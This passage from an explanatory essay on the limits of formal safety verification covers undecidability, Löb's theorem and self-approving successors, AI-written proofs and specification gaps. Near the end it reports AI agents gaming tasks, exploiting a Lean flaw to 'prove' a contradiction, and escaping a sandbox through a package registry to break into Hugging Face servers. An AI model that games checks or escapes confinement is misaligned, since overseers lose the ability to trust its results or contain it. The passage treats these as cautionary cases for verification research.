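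Pérez-Acle characterises exactly the rules about visible behaviour that evidence can confirm. For each such rule, a computer can generate a list of finite records such that a program complies if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. "Sign the log before moving" is an example. He advises people to write requirements in this form where they can. Such requirements suit audits, but they can't replace prohibitions, because a robot can sign the log and then drive into a ward it is prohibited from entering.

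Time limits make all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrived well before the limit would be wrong. Pérez-Acle assumes that programs can simulate one another efficiently and refer to their own code. In his experiment with eight gatekeepers and eight time limits, the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was always right about its own adversary, while the other seven were always wrong about theirs.

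This obstacle comes from adversaries and rarely arises in ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program at all lengths. However, random programs are a poor guide to programs from a capable AI, which could deliberately delay a violation.

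The gatekeeper can still work if it does not have to accept every safe program. Let O be the set of programs it must accept and P the set of safe programs. The gatekeeper needs a set A, with O ⊆ A ⊆ P, whose members a computer can recognise. For example, the hospital might put into O only delivery programs written from an approved template. The theorems do not settle whether suitable templates exist for more capable systems, which is an engineering question.

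### Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to derive a limit from the amount of information in a system's behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy".

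His theorem concerns any theory that proves only true statements, can express P and K, and has proofs that a computer can list. Beyond some number n, such a theory can prove no statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n.

If the theory could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all its proofs until it found one for a given n, and then print that x. This program would describe x using only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n this total is less than n, so K(x) would be less than n, although the theory had proved that it was greater.

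The proof is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's inference that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. The theorem rules out proofs that x is both compliant and complex, not proofs that x is compliant. Suppose the policy is that a robot's speed must not exceed 2 metres a second, and the input is a noisy camera image with very high complexity. A checker can confirm compliance by reading the speed from the output and ignoring the image.

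Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant strings make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings. This assumption doesn't help, because the policy "the first bit is 0" allows half of all strings and a checker can certify every one of them. The argument establishes only Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that a theory can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds some limit, which is a consequence of incompleteness but not a limit on safety checks. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output, but that would be impossible if compliance had no proof in the theory.

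### Löb's theorem

People can see that Pérez-Acle's uncertifiable program is safe because they trust the gatekeeper's rules. If those rules are a theory T, then for T to justify the same conclusion this way, it would have to prove that whatever it proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that it already proves.

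If T proves □X → X, where □X means "T proves X", then T also proves X. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove that statement. For example, if T proved "if T proves that the wheeled robot can safely drive down the stairs, then the robot can", T would also prove that the robot can safely drive down the stairs.

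The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". It also relies on T being able to prove certain facts about its own proofs. If T proves A, then T proves that A is provable in T, and T can prove that this holds. T also proves that if A → B and A are both provable in T, then so is B. The proof assumes that T proves □X → X.

1. Since L implies □L → X, T can prove □L → □(□L → X).
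2. Combining proofs gives □L → (□□L → □X).
3. T recognises its own proofs, so □L → □□L.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □L → □X.
5. Line 4 and the assumption give □L → X.
6. Line 5 is what L states, so T has proved L.
7. T recognises this proof, so it proves □L.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give X.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which X is a contradiction. Because no contradiction is true, "T is consistent" is equivalent to "if T proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". If T proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem T would prove a contradiction.

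### Why an agent cannot simply approve its successor

Suppose version 1 of the robot's software acts only when T proves that the action is safe. Version 2 is faster and follows the same rule with the same theory. Before installing version 2, version 1 would have to prove in T that installing it is safe.

It cannot do so by predicting each action. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, point out that an agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Version 1 can prove the general statement that version 2 performs an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action *is* safe, it needs one more premise for every action b that version 2 might take:

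If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T proves this premise only for actions that it can prove safe. If T proved the premise for all actions, it would prove that all actions are safe, including driving down the stairs. So version 1 cannot in general approve version 2, even though both follow the same rule.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. They call agents that approve highly similar successors "tiling" agents, because the successors form a repeating pattern. The obstacle is easy to confuse with undecidability. In the online discussion *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposes requiring a safety proof for every modification and accepting the loss of some safe modifications that have no proof. Another replies that researchers on the obstacle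 start from this strategy, and that they worry the agent may be unable to approve even a copy of itself, not that it will lose some safe modifications.

### What the repairs cost

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that nobody has built in full. It runs a problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code, surroundings and utility function. It replaces its code only after proving that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. It therefore never makes an improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

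*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses the Gödel machine, which must prove that an action raises utility, together with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents, which must prove that it achieves a goal. Both face the same obstacle. If new code is useful because of what it will later prove, the machine needs a justification for relying on those proofs. It can avoid this problem for changes such as a faster sorting routine, whose benefit it can prove directly.

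The simplest repair gives each generation a weaker theory than the one before. If T₂ consists of T₁ and the axiom "whatever T₁ proves is true", an agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁. Repeating this step up to T₁₀₀ allows a longer chain, but an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can still have only 99 successors, each able to prove less than the one before, even though successors are meant to be improvements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they regard the underlying puzzles as only partly solved.

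Some later repairs restrict the agent or its environment. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion of what an agent may assert. To make this work for successors, it suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove that their environment has a suitable causal structure, but an agent in a real hospital may be unable to prove this.

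Fallenstein and Soares admit that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. If they are right, the obstacle may mostly reflect a gap in current theory, and future AI systems may not face it in this form.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar brought the idea to HOL4, another proof assistant for HOL. They implemented the principle "if HOL proves φ, then φ" by building a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and they ensured that φ means the same inside the model as outside. To build the model, they had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, which HOL cannot prove. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the principle covers only proofs that don't use the assumption. To extend the method to systems that replace themselves,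 they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

This showed that a proof assistant can carry out the reasoning, but not that a robot could use it. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a foundation assessing the research, noted that the researchers had formalised a proof system but apparently had not implemented an executable proof checker inside HOL. A reply to the review described the follow-on project as "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL.

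For a limit such as staying out of Ward 3, engineers can avoid much of the problem by making sure the agent can't change the checker. If a fixed checker like the Airlock controls every command, the hospital can replace the robot's planner as often as it likes. The safety proof doesn't rely on the planner's beliefs or theorems, so no version of the planner has to approve the next. The problem returns if the system can also replace the checker.

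### Trust without proof

Later work mostly changes what counts as trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. One such logic, KD45, includes the principle that an agent never believes a contradiction. If □ means "the agent believes", this principle is the assumption of Löb's theorem with a contradiction for X, so the logic becomes inconsistent. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this. Any such replacement must give up or weaken at least one principle that the proof of Löb's theorem uses, or restrict what agents can state about themselves.

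*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates how likely a statement is to be true from the arguments it has received, and revises the estimate when it receives new ones. If the program learns that a convincing argument for X exists, it could reasonably raise its estimate for X at once, before receiving the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this kind of self-trust because the estimate can change later, which also means the estimate is not a guarantee.

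In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that maximise expected utility instead of waiting for proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties when they modify themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looks best before it makes any observations. Such an agent may preserve its goals, but that protects the hospital only if those goals were safe to begin with.

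## What proofs cost now that AI systems write them

For decades, a strong practical objection to verifying large systems was that experts had to write the proofs by hand, so a safety proof might exist but take too much work to find. AI systems have greatly reduced the work of finding proofs and somewhat reduced the work of writing the statements to be proved. They have helped far less with proofs about large neural networks, because it is still unclear what a useful formal statement about such a network would be.

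### Twenty-five person-years for seL4

The standard example of how much work proofs took before AI systems wrote them is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the core program that controls what every other program on a computer can do, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified seL4, the first complete proof dates from 2009 and covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for every line of code it covers. Designing, writing and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and the group thought it could repeat the work in under ten. At the original rate, 100,000 lines of software for the hospital's robot would take more than 300 person-years.

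Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the verification found another 144. But verifying changes to the kernel also took a lot of labour. One set of new features took several months to design and write, and then at least a year and a half of labour to verify. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, finished the security proofs for the AArch64 processor design in August 2026, more than two years after it had proved that the kernel works correctly on that design.

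### Millions of lines in days

As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that language models had failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback on their errors. That same month, de Moura (2026) recalled in the talk *Lean* that nobody had expected the AI-written proof of the zlib library to be possible yet.

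By the autumn, AI systems were writing proofs on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the model Claude, working largely on its own, turned the theorem's proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Two months later the same task took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In November the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. In 2014, Kornai had seen no prospect of such a proof. Axiom also found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers during the work. Individual mathematicians can do similar work on a smaller scale. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how to verify one's own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

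AI systems now write proofs about software too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to verify the main software library of the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the library's machine code. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

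Scores on CLEVER, the set of 161 small programming problems in Lean, have risen just as sharply. A system has to write a specification equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program is correct. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems did this for one problem, with a ten-minute time limit. Sosso and colleagues report up to 59 in 2026. That figure is misleadingly low because about half of the reference specifications are faulty. Their three AI systems solved between 75.2% and 96.2% of the problems with sound specifications.

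Checking a proof takes much less work than finding it, but checking a very large one can still require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

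### What the Lean code certifies

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, discusses what proofs checked in Lean establish. His main example is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. By his count, around 45% of them came with Lean code, while Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

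Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement in the file, so somebody still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper, for example, is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI didn't claim that the code covered more.

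Even a two-line statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If someone states the theorem for all natural numbers, it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, although nobody can prove it.

Long statements are much harder to check. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence because the theorem states that a list of groups is complete. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list, which would make the theorem false.

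The same reasoning fails for most safety norms. If the hospital's engineers define "harm" too narrowly, the statement "the robot never harms anyone" becomes easier to prove, so a proof of it is not evidence that the definition is right.

### Where cheap proofs help

Claude could verify 123 libraries partly because nobody had to write a new specification for each. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random inputs to try to make it crash. The proofs show that 239 of these test programs always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of processor running Linux. These guarantees are valuable, but a program that never crashed could meet them and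 still calculate ten times the right dose of a medicine.

Signal needed more work on the specification. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. These contain the specifications, which an AI agent wrote under human guidance, and a formal description of the processor's instructions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude from their work at a verification company that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications and models.

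Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with limits that are already formal. A travel agent's AI could prove more quickly that a booking stays under €2,000, and it could become practical for the hospital to verify all the software that controls the robot's brakes. A better prover adds almost nothing to Gewirth's argument, because it can't make an amoralist accept the goodness axiom.

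A better prover also doesn't correct for what a model of the world leaves out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated computing environment escaped and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through a software package registry, which had limited access to the internet. Kang and Kim point out that the tests of the environment had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the real one could also be made to send other requests. A proof based on the same model of the environment would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

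*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations of norms from ordinary language into formal logic are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. A prover that can prove almost any true statement will then produce correct proofs of many statements that don't express the intended norms. Relying on those proofs may be worse than having none.

### Provers that aim for acceptance

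Proving something by hand also forces people to examine the specification. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to some 300 changes in the kernel's abstract specification, many because the proof had exposed design mistakes. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs has no incentive to point out that a theorem is suspiciously easy. If "the robot moves slowly near people" doesn't specify how near, the system can choose the reading that is easiest to prove.

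Flaws in the checker also become more dangerous. Suppose one attempted proof in a million exploits such a flaw by chance. The probability that at least one attempt does so is about 0.1% if people make 1,000 attempts, but over 99.99% if AI agents make ten million. Agents that deliberately look for flaws need far fewer attempts. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent used a recent flaw in Lean, since fixed, to prove a contradiction in two different ways, either of which would have been enough to "prove" any robot safe. They also report that most of the agents in the July incident had already cheated on their assigned tasks before they attacked Hugging Face.

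Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against part of this by separating the two jobs. Their prover agents work towards an already approved specification, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves exactly that specification. The provers therefore can't substitute an easier statement, though they can still exploit a loophole in the approved one.

Mistakes in shared definitions can also spread to every proof that uses them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large-scale effort to formalise mathematics but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A shared library of definitions of "harm" or "consent" would carry the same risk, with less agreement about the right definitions.

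### Specifications written by AI

Optimists reply that AI can also draft specifications, find faults in them and repair them, and there is good evidence for this on small problems. In the CLEVER audit, AI systems wrote better specifications than people had. They also found far more faults than an earlier method based on automatically generated tests, which had flagged only 18 of the problems. In preliminary experiments, the strongest agents sometimes proposed a correction and then proved the corrected statement.

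Formalising real software also exposes bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asked an AI model to formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the remaining code is correct. ARIA is paying for tools that should make such work routine.

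AI systems are less good at guessing which of several reasonable meanings somebody had in mind. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all admissible readings of the problems on which its specification had not yet matched the reference. The reference was sound for 24 of these problems, but one of Claude's readings matched it in only 9. The other readings were often defensible too, so the mismatches were largely due to the English descriptions. For a norm such as "do not harm people", it would be very useful if an AI system could show the hospital dozens of cases in which two definitions conflict, though the hospital would still have to decide each case.

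### Neural networks

All these successes concern mathematics or ordinary code. Neural networks are harder to verify, partly because simple methods of bounding their outputs give very loose bounds. Suppose a tiny network takes a number between 0 and 1, copies it to two neurons and subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks each neuron's range separately uses only the fact that both values are between 0 and 1, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1.

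The verifier can improve this bound by dividing the input range into ten parts. Within each part the two neurons differ by at most 0.1, so the output must be between −0.1 and 0.1. But with three inputs, dividing each range into ten gives 1,000 combinations, and a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Modern verifiers avoid most of this work by tracking how neurons depend on each other, but their bounds still tend to loosen as networks get deeper.

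The properties that researchers can prove also become less useful as networks grow. In 2017, researchers at Stanford verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, so they could state directly that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has since included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The typical property for such a classifier is local robustness, which means that small enough changes to a particular image do not change its label. Kimi K2.5, one of the models that Sosso and colleagues tested, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

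Local robustness is easy to state because it only compares the network's answers with each other and doesn't require them to be right. To prove that the robot's camera network recognises every person, the hospital would need a formula for which images show a person, and with that formula it would hardly need the network. Kang and Kim make the general point that no mathematical definition can settle whether what a system has learned from data is true of the world. Lean lists TorchLean, a tool released in May 2026 that connects the prover to PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks. TorchLean should make it easier to reason about networks in Lean, but it doesn't supply a formula for which images show a person.

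Language models have the same problem. "The model never prints this exact password" is precise, but a short filter can enforce it without any proof about the network. People want limits like "the model never helps anyone make a dangerous virus," which nobody knows how to write as a formula about a trillion parameters.

Engineers therefore mostly check what a network does instead of proving what it will do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that monitoring agents as they run is the only approach with demonstrated use in real products, and that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that handle customers' transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Similarly, a hospital's monitor could keep the robot out of Ward 3 without the medicines ever being delivered.
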